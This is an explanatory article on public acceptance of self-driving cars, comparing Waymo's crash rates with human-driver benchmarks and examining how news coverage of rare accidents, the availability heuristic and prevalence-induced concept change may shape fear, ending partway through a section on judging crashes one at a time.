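# Public acceptance of self-driving cars and the fear of rare accidents

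## Self-driving cars and their accident record

A self-driving car uses software, cameras and other sensors to do some or all of the steering, braking and accelerating. These cars now carry paying passengers in several American cities, and they crash much less often than human drivers on the streets where researchers have compared the two. That doesn't guarantee that the public will accept them. As a technology gets safer, each remaining accident is more unusual, and it may draw more news coverage and cause more fear than an ordinary crash would. Judging that idea requires facts about the accident record, which is still too limited in places to support conclusions.

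### Driverless cars and driver assistance

The term "self-driving" is used for two different products. A *driverless car* does all the driving itself within set areas and conditions, with no human ready to take over. Engineers call this Level 4, after a scale from the standards body SAE International. A driverless car that sells rides to the public is a *robotaxi*. Waymo, the dominant American operator, began as Google's self-driving car project and opened its public service in Phoenix in 2020. *Driver assistance* is software that steers and brakes, but a human must watch the road and remains responsible. Tesla's Autopilot is the best-known example.

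A Tesla on Autopilot has a driver who is responsible for preventing crashes, while a robotaxi has nobody in the driver's seat. News stories and polls often treat the two as the same, partly because of their names. Tesla sells a driver-assistance package called Full Self-Driving and also operates robotaxis, so "a self-driving Tesla" can mean either. The crash data also come from the same source. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes of vehicles with any automation above Level 1 (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026, *Rise of the machines*). If a survey doesn't define "self-driving cars", respondents are left to picture whichever kind was last in the news. An Autopilot death can therefore lower trust in robotaxis even though it isn't part of their crash record.

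### Crash rates and the human benchmark

A *crash rate* is the number of crashes of a stated severity per million miles driven. Raw crash counts are a poor guide to safety because a growing fleet can have more crashes even if its driving improves every year. Waymo's driverless mileage in Phoenix alone grew from 74,000 miles in 2020 to 20.9 million in 2024. A crash rate must also be compared with a *human benchmark*, the crash rate of human drivers on comparable roads.

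The "68% lower" figure that circulated widely in the summer of 2026 comes from a study by Teoh and two colleagues. The three work with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. They read the narrative of each incident in the federal crash reports for Level 4 vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They needed this step because the federal order at that time covered any physical contact, while human drivers report only some of their crashes. Of the 736 incidents in their final sample, 78% were too minor to count.

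That left 64 crashes for Waymo cars with no human driver aboard, over about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas, excluding freeways, were involved in police-reported crashes 900,509 times over about 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million. Waymo's rate was therefore 68% lower (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). Average human drivers would have had about 203 crashes over Waymo's 50 million miles.

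Comparisons of crash rates between self-driving fleets and human drivers have to count the same thing for both. American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving about 10.5 million vehicles. That makes 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A fleet's record is a count of its vehicles in crashes, so it should be compared with the second figure. Using the first would make the fleet look roughly 75% worse than it is.

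### Waymo's record, and why the percentages differ

Waymo publishes its own comparison with human drivers, which by June 2026 covered 271.3 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas. The company reports 82% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark (about 180 instead of an expected 1,020) and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death (about three instead of an expected 58).

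| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious enough to report to police, 2021–2024 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower | Teoh and colleagues |
| Nonfatal injury, 2021–2024 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% lower | Teoh and colleagues |
| Any reported injury, through June 2026 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower | Waymo |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle, through June 2026 | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower | Waymo |
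| Serious injury or death, through June 2026 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower | Waymo |

The method behind Waymo's figures has been peer reviewed. Kusano and colleagues published an analysis of 56.7 million miles in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. According to Waymo's summary, there were 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections and 92% fewer with pedestrians. Waymo staff wrote much of this literature, which is why the IIHS study matters. Even that study relies on Waymo for its mileage, because no national rule requires operators to publish it and most do not. Waymo's good record is little evidence of how safe Tesla's robotaxis or anyone else's are.

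Differences in crash severity account for some of the spread in the table. In many minor crashes, another driver hits a Waymo, which careful driving by the Waymo can only partly prevent. Of the 64 Waymos in the IIHS sample, 28 were stopped before the crash. Waymo's rate of driving into the back of another vehicle was 91% below the human rate, while its rate of being hit from behind was only 40% below. Crashes with a stationary car also tend to be mild. IIHS researchers judged only 14% of incidents with a stopped Level 4 vehicle to be possibly worth reporting to the police, against about 43% of those at 11 to 44 miles per hour.

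The choice of benchmark can matter even more. In San Francisco, Waymo compares its cars with a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27 for nominally the same place. Waymo starts from the county's records, gives extra weight to the dense districts where its cars drive most, and adjusts for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. Teoh and colleagues use the whole urbanised area and don't adjust for underreporting, but they also exclude trivial incidents from Waymo's count. Waymo's method yields a 90% reduction in injury crashes for the city. The IIHS rates used by Teoh and colleagues yield 76%, and only 35% for all police-reportable crashes. All three comparisons favour Waymo, but the exact percentage deserves less trust than it usually gets.

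Both comparisons leave out freeways, so these numbers don't cover every type of road. Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, interviewed several researchers who think it is too early to celebrate. Henry Liu of the University of Michigan objected that Waymo has driven mostly on streets with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or less. The IIHS data partly support him: nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened where the limit was 25 or lower, compared with 8% of the human ones. Philip Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, said that any software update could make a car's past record a poor guide to its future safety.

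Koopman also noted that Waymo's cars carry no passenger for about half of their mileage in California, so there is nobody inside to hurt. Teoh and colleagues agree that this lowers the injury figures, and 31 of their 64 crashed Waymos were empty. Empty cars cannot explain the whole gap, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and airbag crashes are also down by 82%. The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so beating it shows that a car is safer than people as they actually drive, but not that it is safer than a sober and attentive driver.

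### What the record cannot yet say about deaths

This evidence does not establish whether driverless cars kill fewer people. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to tell, and it reports deaths only within the wider category of serious injuries.

The U.S. Department of Transportation estimated 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles for 2025 in *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026). The rate for the first half of 2026 was 1.02, according to Potter in *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History*. Waymo's cars have driven 271.3 million miles, so at the 2025 rate one would expect about three deaths (2.713 × 1.10).

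Three is probably too low a figure for comparison. The national rate counts each death once and divides the total by the miles driven by all vehicles, whereas a fatal crash involving a Waymo counts fully toward Waymo's total, however many other cars took part. The IIHS data allow a closer comparison. Human drivers in Waymo's cities had 4,895 involvements in fatal crashes over those 222 billion miles, or about six per 271.3 million miles. Six may be somewhat high, because Waymo drives on slower streets.

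Through June 2026, Waymo cars had been in two fatal crashes. Human drivers would have been expected to have three or six, depending on the estimate, but the difference could be due to luck. Rare, independent events follow the Poisson distribution, in which the chance of seeing *k* events when the long-run average is *m* equals e^(−m) × m^k / k!. If Waymo's cars were exactly as dangerous as human drivers, the chance of two or fewer fatal crashes would be about 6% with six expected and about 42% with three expected. A count of two is consistent with any true average between roughly 0.2 and 7.2. Even zero fatal crashes would have been only barely convincing if three were expected, since chance alone would produce that result about 5% of the time. The evidence on serious injuries is stronger, because luck can't plausibly explain three crashes where 58 were expected.

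A calculation in Zipper's article shows how unstable such small numbers are. Matthew Raifman, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, divided Waymo's mileage at the time, 127 million, by its two fatal crashes. The result, one per 64 million miles, was worse than the American average of about one death per 80 million. Over the following months, to the end of June, Waymo drove another 144 million miles without a further fatal crash, and the same calculation now gives one per 136 million, which is better than the average. Koopman expects a clear comparison at around 2 billion miles. The RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, estimated in a 2016 study that demonstrating safety would take anywhere from hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles.

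These counts also do not separate crashes by fault. *Has a Waymo Car Ever Caused a Fatal Accident?* (Reyes, 2026), a Texas law firm's review, lists three fatal crashes involving Waymos through August 2026. The earliest was in San Francisco in January 2025, when a Tesla travelling at a reported 98 miles per hour hit vehicles waiting at a red light, including an empty Waymo (*Waymo Crash Data*, another law firm's compilation). In Tempe, Arizona, that September, a motorcycle struck the rear corner of a Waymo that was slowing to turn right, and a second vehicle then hit the rider. Police later identified that vehicle's driver in connection with a hit-and-run charge. In Dallas in August 2026, according to the preliminary police account, an SUV hit a pedestrian and threw him into the opposite lane, where he came into contact with an unoccupied Waymo. Waymo reported that this contact occurred at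 about 5 miles per hour.

On these accounts, human drivers played the main part in the San Francisco and Dallas crashes. Tempe is less clear because the hit-and-run does not explain why the motorcycle hit the Waymo, and Reyes cautions that the records do not prove the cause of any of the three deaths. Some of the evidence comes from Waymo's own reports, and federal crash data do not record fault, as NBC Bay Area pointed out after the San Francisco crash. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes were Waymo's fault* found a similar pattern across 45 major crashes, attributing most of them to human error. The crash most clearly Waymo's fault was due to a mechanical failure in which a front wheel came off.

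The clearest case of an automated car killing someone was in 2018, when an Uber development vehicle struck a pedestrian in Arizona. A test operator was behind the wheel, so the car was not driverless in the sense used here. The other notorious crash, in San Francisco in October 2023, was not fatal. A human driver hit a pedestrian, who landed under a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, and the robotaxi then dragged her about 20 feet to the kerb.

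### The human toll, and a puzzle

The Department of Transportation estimated that 36,640 people died in US traffic crashes in 2025, about 100 a day. In the first half of 2026 the toll was 16,750, or about 93 a day, which is low by American standards. Few of these deaths become national news. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* called a robotaxi crash of any kind "big news", while police receive reports of more than 15,000 crashes of human-driven cars every day. CBS News' headline about the Dallas death, *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026), gave the robotaxi's brand but called the SUV a "car".

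Jonathan Adkins, who heads the association of state highway safety offices, complained in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect driverless cars to be flawless but quietly accept what human drivers do. He is speaking as an advocate, but the mismatch he describes is real. Studies put the crash rate of Google's cars 64% below that of human drivers in 2017, and Waymo's 55% below in 2024 and 68% below in 2026, so the measured advantage goes back years and is not shrinking. Public trust has been less steady. Teoh and colleagues write that the Uber and Cruise crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down both programmes, and in July 2026 Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* still described public trust as something driverless cars had to earn.

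## How rarer accidents can cause more fear

One possible reason why trust has lagged behind the safety record is the *news-salience effect*, in which each accident gets more coverage and causes more fear as accidents become rarer. When crashes become unusual, editors pick them out for coverage, the audience remembers the vivid ones, and people then judge the danger from memory instead of statistics. Research supports each step, and most of it is older than self-driving cars. The size of the combined effect is a separate and important question.

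### What editors select

In *The Structure of Foreign News*, the Norwegian peace researchers Galtung and Ruge (1965) listed twelve factors that make an event more likely to become news. Media scholars now call such factors *news values*. One is unexpectedness: good news stories are "unexpected or rare, or preferably both". Another is negativity, for which they gave several reasons. Bad events are quick, so an accidental death fits between two issues of a daily paper, while raising a person takes years. People also tend to agree that a bad event is bad. And in a society that expects progress, steady improvement is too ordinary to report, while setbacks stand out. They suggested looking for the reverse pattern where decline is normal, such as during a prominent person's final illness, when the slightest improvement makes news.

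A falling crash rate makes a very poor news story by Galtung and Ruge's criteria, because it happens slowly, on no particular day, and to nobody in particular. A crash is sudden and plainly bad, and the better the safety record, the less anyone expects it. But one of the criteria makes a robotaxi crash less newsworthy, because there is no driver to name. Galtung and Ruge thought that news favours events with an identifiable person behind them, and that an accident put down to technical error has to be more harmful to make up for the lack of one.

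They also proposed that the same preferences operate at every step between the event and the reader, including the choices of the reporter, the news agency, the editor and the reader. Small preferences can then compound. If four people in a row are each twice as likely to select an unusual event as an ordinary one, the unusual event is sixteen times as likely to be selected by all four.

These claims rested more on reasoning than on measurement. Galtung and Ruge called their first eight factors common-sense psychology and had no observations of journalists at work. Their data were 1,262 newspaper cuttings about crises in Congo, Cuba and Cyprus, and they had no independent record of events to compare them against. Harcup and O'Neill (2001), in *What Is News?*, later checked the list against three British national dailies and proposed a revised one that kept surprise and bad news. Van der Meer,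 Kroon and colleagues (2019), in *Mediatization and the disproportionate attention to negative news*, state that some incidents get more attention partly because they are rare.

### What the audience remembers

Selective news does harm mainly when people don't correct for it, and the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, gave a reason to think they often don't. People use the *availability heuristic* when they judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. This usually works because common things are easier to recall, but it fails when something other than frequency makes recall easy.

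In one experiment, 152 people judged whether each of five consonants, including K, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in the third position. But people can think of words much more easily by their first letter, and 105 of the 152 chose the first position for most of the letters.

In another experiment, closer to crash news, participants heard a list of 19 very famous people of one sex and 20 less famous people of the other. Those asked to recall the names remembered an average of 12.3 of the very famous ones and 8.4 of the others. Of the 99 participants asked instead which sex had more names, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the more famous names. News coverage may similarly make robotaxi crashes easier to remember, so that they seem more common than other crashes even when they are rarer.

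The famous names were outnumbered by only one, however, so the experiment does not show that news coverage could outweigh a tenfold fall in crashes. When Tversky and Kahneman asked people how often pairs of words had appeared in a recording, the estimates rose with the true number and were only slightly biased toward memorable pairs.

Tversky and Kahneman based their point about accidents on everyday experience and ran no experiment. They wrote that many readers must have felt a "temporary rise" in the chance of an accident after passing an overturned car. If fear fades after each crash, fewer crashes leave more time for it to fade. But they also cite memory studies in which people judged repeated items to be more frequent when the repetitions were further apart, probably because each one then left a separate memory. A crash every few months may be remembered as a distinct event in a way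 that an everyday crash between human drivers cannot.

There is better evidence that people misjudge causes of death. A 1978 study by Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues, summarised in Read the Sequences' *Availability*, found that participants thought accidents killed about as many people as disease, although disease killed about sixteen times as many. They also thought homicide was more common than suicide, when in fact suicide was twice as common. Selective reporting is an obvious explanation, but accidents and murders are also frightening in themselves, and comparing causes of death cannot separate the two effects.

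### A model of selective reporting

In *Man-Bites-Dog Business Cycles* (2014), the economist Kristoffer Nimark modelled editorial selection mathematically to explain why economies sometimes swing sharply without a matching change in their underlying condition. The paper starts from the newsroom saying that a dog biting a man is not news but a man biting a dog is. Statistical agencies publish their figures on schedule, whatever the figures are, but whether a news report appears depends on what happened. Nimark's example is a Bloomberg Television segment on the shares whose prices moved most that day. Somebody who knew the stock market only from that segment would think it far more volatile than it is.

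Nimark defines a *man-bites-dog signal* as one for which the less likely of any two outcomes is the likelier to get a report. Take a rare outcome and a common one, and let *a* be the chance that the rare one gets a report when it happens and *b* the same chance for the common one. The definition requires *a* to be greater than *b*. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, then gives

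odds of rare to common in the news = (*a* / *b*) × odds of rare to common in real life

Since *a* / *b* is greater than 1, the rare outcome takes up a larger share of the news than of real life.

A hypothetical example shows how much news coverage can overrepresent crashes. Suppose one robotaxi trip in 100,000 ends in a crash, and the news reports half of all crashes but only one in a million uneventful trips. A crash is then 500,000 times as likely to be reported as an uneventful trip. Since there are about 100,000 uneventful trips for every crash, the news would carry about five crash stories for every story about an uneventful trip.

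If crashes become ten times rarer and reporters choose stories as before, the odds fall from 5:1 to 1:2, and readers see less about crashes than they used to. Selective reporting therefore exaggerates the danger, but the apparent danger grows as crashes become rarer only if reporters respond to that rarity. In this example, they could at most double the share of crashes they cover, from half to all. Any further growth would have to come from more and longer stories about each crash. Nimark's definition ranks outcomes by how unusual they are, but doesn't specify how quickly reporting increases as an outcome becomes rarer.

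The people in Nimark's model also know how editors choose stories and allow for it. They treat a day without crash news as mild evidence that nothing unusual happened. They would not overestimate how common crashes are, however selective newspapers were, so the news-salience effect can occur only if readers at least partly ignore this selection.

Even careful readers should react strongly to this kind of news. The appearance of a report is itself evidence of an extreme outcome, so they change their beliefs more than they would after a routine bulletin of the same accuracy. A vague report can leave them less certain than no report at all. In the model, this happens when the variance of the report's error exceeds σ² / (1 − 1/γ), where σ² is the variance of outcomes when no report appears and γσ² is the variance when one does, with γ > 1. If γ = 4, the error variance must be more than a third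 larger than σ². First reports of a robotaxi crash, before anyone knows whether the software was at fault, could well be that vague. Some alarm after a rare crash may therefore be reasonable.

The evidence for the model is mixed. Nimark fitted it to American economic data, and in a 2013 version of the paper the best fit came from a rival model in which public information arrived every quarter and volatility changed for reasons outside the model. Nimark acknowledged that this might cast doubt on the proposed mechanism. The model is much more useful for working out exactly what selective reporting implies than for measuring it.

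### How much coverage has to grow

A small formula shows why the size of the effect matters so much. It is an illustration and not a fitted model. Let *r* be the crash rate and *M* the miles driven, so that the number of crashes is *rM*. Suppose coverage per crash equals *k* × *r*^(−*e*), where *k* sets the general level of coverage and *e* is the *coverage elasticity*, the number that says how fast coverage per crash grows as the crash rate falls. For small changes, a 1% fall in the rate raises coverage per crash by about *e*%. Total coverage is the number of crashes times the coverage of each:

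*rM* × *k* × *r*^(−*e*) = *kM* × *r*^(1−*e*)

If the crash rate falls by 90% and the miles stay the same, the results are as follows.

| Coverage elasticity *e* | Coverage per crash, compared with before | Total coverage, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 0.32 |
| 1 | 10 times | 1.00 |
| 1.3 | 20 times | 2.0 |

People often confuse two claims about rare accidents and fear. Both concern *perceived danger*, which is how likely or how bad people believe an accident to be, regardless of the measured rate. The *weaker claim* is that perceived danger falls as accidents fall, but by less than the real danger does. The *stronger claim* is that total coverage and perceived danger rise as accidents fall. If perceived danger is proportional to total coverage, the weaker claim requires an *e* between 0 and 1, and the stronger claim requires an *e* above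 1. If *e* is exactly 1, a tenfold improvement in safety leaves perceived danger unchanged.

For the stronger claim to hold at *e* = 1.3, each remaining crash has to get twenty times the coverage it would have had before. That is easy to imagine for a crash that would once have received two lines in a local paper, but much harder for one that already leads the national news, because space for news is limited.

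Perceived danger may not be proportional to coverage. If it varied with the square root of coverage and *e* = 0, a tenfold fall in crashes would cut coverage to a tenth but perceived danger only to about a third. The weaker claim would then be true even with no news-salience effect, because people's fears would change less than proportionally with what they read. So a smaller fall in fear than in danger doesn't by itself show that rarity was the cause.

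The stronger claim has no such support as long as less coverage means less fear. It could be true with an *e* below 1 only if fear depends on how coverage is spread as well as how much there is. This is possible, because one story that runs for a week may frighten people more than ten short items of the same total length.

### When the fleet grows

Holding the miles fixed simplifies the arithmetic, but fleets are now expanding quickly. If miles grow 100-fold while the crash rate per mile falls 10-fold, the number of crashes rises 10-fold. Total coverage would then rise 10-fold with *e* = 0 and about 32-fold with *e* = 0.5.

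A surge in robotaxi crash stories is therefore not evidence for the stronger claim, which is about what happens when accidents fall. When the fleet is growing, readers would be right to infer from the surge that there are more robotaxi crashes, but wrong to infer that a ride has become more dangerous. A crash story doesn't correct that mistake, because it reports the crash and not the miles driven safely since the last one. To detect a news-salience effect in a growing fleet, researchers have to measure coverage per crash.

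The formula measures rarity per mile, but an editor is more likely to notice how many crashes happen in a week. In the example just given, crashes become ten times rarer per mile but ten times more frequent per week. With *e* = 0.5, coverage per crash rises to 3.2 times its old level if editors respond to the rate per mile, and drops to about a third of it if they respond to the weekly number. While the fleet is growing fast, the weekly number seems closer to how newsrooms judge rarity. If so, each robotaxi crash will get less attention as weekly crashes become more common.

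### Rarity and novelty

Robotaxi crashes are also unusual today because robotaxis are new. Kahl (2021), in *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars*, summarises an argument by Azim Shariff and colleagues that this novelty will bring outsized coverage of accidents, whose effect will be strengthened by how easily vivid examples come to mind and by the emotions they arouse. Kahl gives the example of a Tesla driver who died in 2016 while using Autopilot, a driver assistance system. Every major American news organisation covered the death, but none of the more than 40,000 other road deaths that year received such widespread coverage.

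The Tesla case fits rarity and novelty equally well, because a death on Autopilot was both uncommon and the first of its kind in America. If novelty drives the coverage, attention per crash should fade as robotaxis become familiar, even if their crash rate never improves. But if rarity drives it, attention should stay high for as long as crashes stay rare, however familiar the cars become. Airliners are the usual example of this, as a crash is still a major story even though few people find jet travel new.

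To separate the effect of novelty from that of rarity, one could compare a city where robotaxis have run for five years with a city where they have just arrived, using crashes of similar severity and frequency. If novelty matters, crashes should get smaller stories in the first city. A trend over time in one place is less useful, because familiarity and the number of crashes grow together there, and both would reduce coverage per crash. Novelty may also fade slowly, since Galtung and Ruge expected a subject that has once made headlines to stay in the news for a while, even when later events are smaller. An early crash can also have more *signal value*, meaning that people learn more from it about the chance of further accidents of the same kind.

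Human drivers crash constantly today, and hardly any of those crashes are reported in the news. A robotaxi crash stands out partly because the car is driverless and partly because there are few robotaxis. Neither reason would apply if nearly all cars were driverless. A crash would then stand out only if crashes were rare overall, and it is not obvious that they would be rare enough to stand out the way air disasters do.

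A rough calculation suggests that Waymo's present record would not make serious crashes rare enough to be exceptional. Dividing the federal estimate of road deaths in 2025 by the death rate gives about 3.3 trillion miles of driving. If every vehicle matched Waymo's reported rate of crashes with a serious injury or death, around 37,000 vehicles a year would be in such crashes, or about 100 a day. This estimate is based on only about three Waymo crashes, so it could be off by a factor of three or so, and it ignores how much safer the roads might become without human drivers. The total would still be only about a twentieth of what the human benchmark implies. But something that happens 100 times a day is not unusual, and cars would have to become much safer again for road crashes to be as exceptional as airliner crashes. Until then, if the rarity explanation is right, most driverless crashes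 will end up as local news.

### Standards that tighten

People could also stay afraid as danger declines, even without news coverage, if they begin to count less clear-cut cases as dangerous when the clear ones disappear. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, tested whether concepts expand in this way in seven experiments with Harvard students. In the simplest, 21 participants saw 1,000 dots one at a time, each for half a second, in colours from very purple to very blue, and pressed a key to say whether each was blue or not. Half the dots came from the blue end of the range throughout for one group, while for the other that share fell in steps to 6% after the first 200 dots.

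The first group judged the dots the same way at the end as at the beginning. The other group began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. The change affected only the ambiguous colours in the middle of the range, and very purple dots still looked purple.

The effect was hard to prevent. It appeared when the researchers told 39 new participants whether blue dots would become rarer. It also appeared in a study of 37 participants, some of whom saw blue dots become rarer suddenly. In a study of 91 people, the researchers told some to be consistent and also offered some of those a chance to win $10 for it. The prize seems to have weakened the shift but not removed it. When blue dots became more common, a group of 22 participants shifted in the opposite direction.

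Two further studies involved judgments with more at stake. In one, as threatening faces became rare, 48 participants became more likely to see ambiguous faces as threatening. In the other, 84 participants acted as an ethics committee and judged 240 research proposals. When the share of unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%, they rejected more of the ambiguous ones, such as a proposal to give people a plant as a remedy for itching when it actually causes itching.

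Levari and colleagues suggest that people who reduce a problem may fail to notice their own success for this reason. This may not apply to fatal crashes, which are clearly accidents, unlike the ambiguous dots in the experiments. The experiments measured the chance that a person would put a given item into a category. Participants didn't report fear or estimate how often anything happened.

Later work shows that the effect depends on feedback. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, repeated the dot task with 51 people and cut the share of blue dots from 50% to 10%. Without feedback, participants again called more ambiguous dots blue. When the computer told them after each answer whether they had been right, they became stricter and called fewer dots blue. The researchers propose that people without feedback notice only that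 they are saying "yes" less often, and compensate, while people with feedback notice their false alarms. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin-lesion images, also found that people became stricter with feedback, but without it they broadened the category only weakly, and that result was statistically uncertain.

The evidence from social judgments is weaker still. A follow-up study with 419 participants reported the effect in judgments of women's body size, but Transparent Replications (2024), a project that repeats published psychology experiments, failed to replicate it with 201. The original researchers largely accepted the result but thought a design with more ambiguous bodies would be more sensitive. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, Albrecht and Spektor doubt that the effect occurs in all kinds of judgment. They discuss one explanation, *range-frequency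 theory*, the idea that people judge an item by its place among others they have recently seen. They support it with a 2022 study by Levari, in which adding more extreme examples of the rare category reduced or removed the shift. If the same is true of road accidents, an occasional terrible crash might stop people from treating minor collisions as serious.

Everyone can see afterwards that a person was killed or injured, but the outcomes of other events are less clear. A robotaxi may brake hard for no visible reason, stop in a junction or touch another car at walking pace, and the public rarely learns whether it made a mistake. Standards could tighten in these cases, which are numerous, since most of the incidents that Teoh and colleagues reviewed were too minor to count.

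A made-up example shows how that could affect perceived danger. Suppose a city has 10 injury crashes and 90 minor incidents a year, and residents find all the injury crashes and 10 of the minor incidents alarming. Injury crashes then fall to one, while minor incidents stay at 90 and residents come to find 20 of them alarming. The number of alarming events rises from 20 to 21, although injury crashes fall by 90%. Even the stronger claim holds here, but only because minor incidents did not decline and residents became twice as likely to find one alarming. If minor incidents had also fallen by 90%, the number of alarming events would have dropped to three, and only the weaker claim would hold.

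## Three views of what crash news does to self-driving cars

Hardly anyone disputes that a robotaxi crash gets more attention than an ordinary one, but people disagree about what follows from that. Jonathan Slotkin, a neurosurgeon, thinks the resulting fear is a mistake that leads to more deaths. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon, expects people to judge driverless cars one crash at a time and thinks they are partly right. Tekedra Mawakana, a co-chief executive of Waymo, expects society to accept even a death that a robotaxi causes.

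### Fear as a costly mistake

On the evening of 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across a third of the city. Waymo's cars treat a dead signal as a four-way stop, and they sometimes ask a remote worker for confirmation. That night the requests came in faster than staff could answer them. Cars stopped with their hazard lights blinking, several of them at the same junctions, while human drivers honked and steered around them.

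Slotkin (2026), in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, opens with this blackout. Videos of the stalled cars spread online, local television covered them, and a member of the city's governing board called for a hearing. Waymo later reported that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections without a crash or an injury, but people heard about the stalled cars instead. Slotkin adds that about 115 Americans die on an average day in crashes with human drivers, and the deaths on the day of the blackout did not make the news. His figure is a little out of date, but the contrast holds with a lower one. Defant (2026), in *Driverless Cars and Human Error*, cites a federal count for 2024 that works out at about 107 deaths a day, and the toll has fallen since.

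Slotkin explains the contrast by distinguishing being safe from feeling safe. Being safe depends on how often people get hurt, while feeling safe depends on what they can see, so making people safer doesn't always make them feel safer. He takes the idea from hospitals, where doctors assumed for years that good clinical results would be enough to earn trust. In one of his examples, a patient's knee replacement goes well, but she overhears two nurses arguing outside her room. She concludes that the staff don't work well together, misses her follow-up appointment and moves to another practice. Patients can't observe the quality of surgery, so they judge by what they can observe, such as a used bandage on the floor. Slotkin thinks people judged Waymo by its stalled cars in the same way.

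He admits to feeling this himself. A month after arguing in *The New York Times* that resistance to driverless cars was leading to deaths, he was riding in a Waymo that stopped behind a construction dumpster and stayed there when the light turned green. The car was behaving as designed and soon drove on, but he found it hard to stop feeling that it was broken.

A safer car saves nobody if people won't use it. If Waymo's results hold as the fleet grows, Slotkin thinks the benefit to public health could rival that of seat belts. People who tolerate human carelessness but insist on flawless machines would then be delaying that benefit. He argues that they hold this double standard partly because of the *better-than-average effect*, the tendency of most people to rate themselves above average at things like driving. They compare the machine with an idealised version of themselves instead of with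 the drivers actually on the road. Defant makes the same complaint, describing human drivers as the control group. *The utilitarian math overwhelming says we should be aggressive in robocar development* concludes that caution needs to be justified just as much as risk does.

Slotkin wants companies to take the fear seriously. He calls feeling safe "part of the safety problem" and wants the industry to measure it and publish the results, as American hospitals have had to do with patients' experiences since 2008. He also wants the federal government to require every operator to report its mileage. He doesn't ask people to forgive machines for everything they forgive in humans. In an interview carried by New Hampshire Public Radio (2025), he said the right standard lies "somewhere in the middle" between tolerating recklessness and demanding perfection.

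The blackout is weaker evidence for all this than it first appears, because it compares one company's cars in one city with every road in the country. At the 2025 death rate, human drivers cover about 91 million miles for each death, and Waymo's whole fleet was driving less than a million miles a day. Average human drivers covering the same miles would have killed someone less than once every three months, so a night without a death was to be expected whoever was driving. The example shows that attention does not follow harm, but it provides almost no evidence about which kind of driver is safer.

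The stalled cars were also a safety problem. Koopman's *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* lists blocked intersections in a power cut among the real safety problems of driverless cars, because a car that stops lowers its own risk but passes some of it on to everyone stuck behind, including fire engines. Crash and injury counts don't include this risk. Slotkin's account gives the number of intersections crossed but not the number of cars that stalled, so a reader can't work out how often the system failed. The omission is awkward because Slotkin complains elsewhere in the essay about crash counts published without mileage.

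People weren't necessarily reading too much into what they saw during the blackout, though Trent Victor, Waymo's director of safety science, told Slotkin that the industry has an "interpretation problem" and not a performance problem. The blackout revealed that many cars can need human help at the same moment, and that the help can run out. A crash rate from ordinary days can't show that. An earthquake could produce the same conditions with much more at stake.

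In the *Times*, Slotkin compared driverless cars to a drug trial that doctors stop early because the treatment is working so well that continuing to give anyone a placebo would be unethical. Schneier, in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, pairs this with an opposing argument from a co-author of *Driving Intelligence: The Green Book*, who thinks a drug trial that had led to so many deaths would surely have been halted. As it stands, that reply doesn't work, because the people who monitor a trial compare deaths among patients who got the drug with deaths among those who didn't. A drug for a deadly disease can pass even if many patients die.

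The comparison does not fully support Slotkin either. A trial assigns patients at random, whereas Waymo chose its cities and streets. Pedestrians also never agreed to take part, as patients in a trial do. Waymo's advantage in serious injuries is so large that the choice of streets is unlikely to explain it all, but the record on deaths is too thin for any monitoring board to stop a trial because of it.

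Slotkin's position requires only that people think driverless cars are more dangerous than they are, and that this keeps a useful number of those cars off the road. Fear could be a harmful mistake even if it had stayed at the same level for ten years and had nothing to do with how unusual crashes are. The weaker claim, that fear falls by less than danger does, would explain why people's overestimate of the danger gets worse as the cars improve. The stronger claim would make his case more urgent.

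### Judging one crash at a time

A photograph from London prompted the kind of judgment Koopman has in mind. Late on 27 June 2026, a Waymo turning right off the Old Kent Road collided with an oncoming motorbike, and a passer-by posted a picture of the scene online. *Autonomous cars do not have to turn Britain into…* (O'Malley, 2026) reports that many people took the picture as conclusive proof that driverless cars are dangerous and should not be on British streets. The picture did not show how often such collisions happen.

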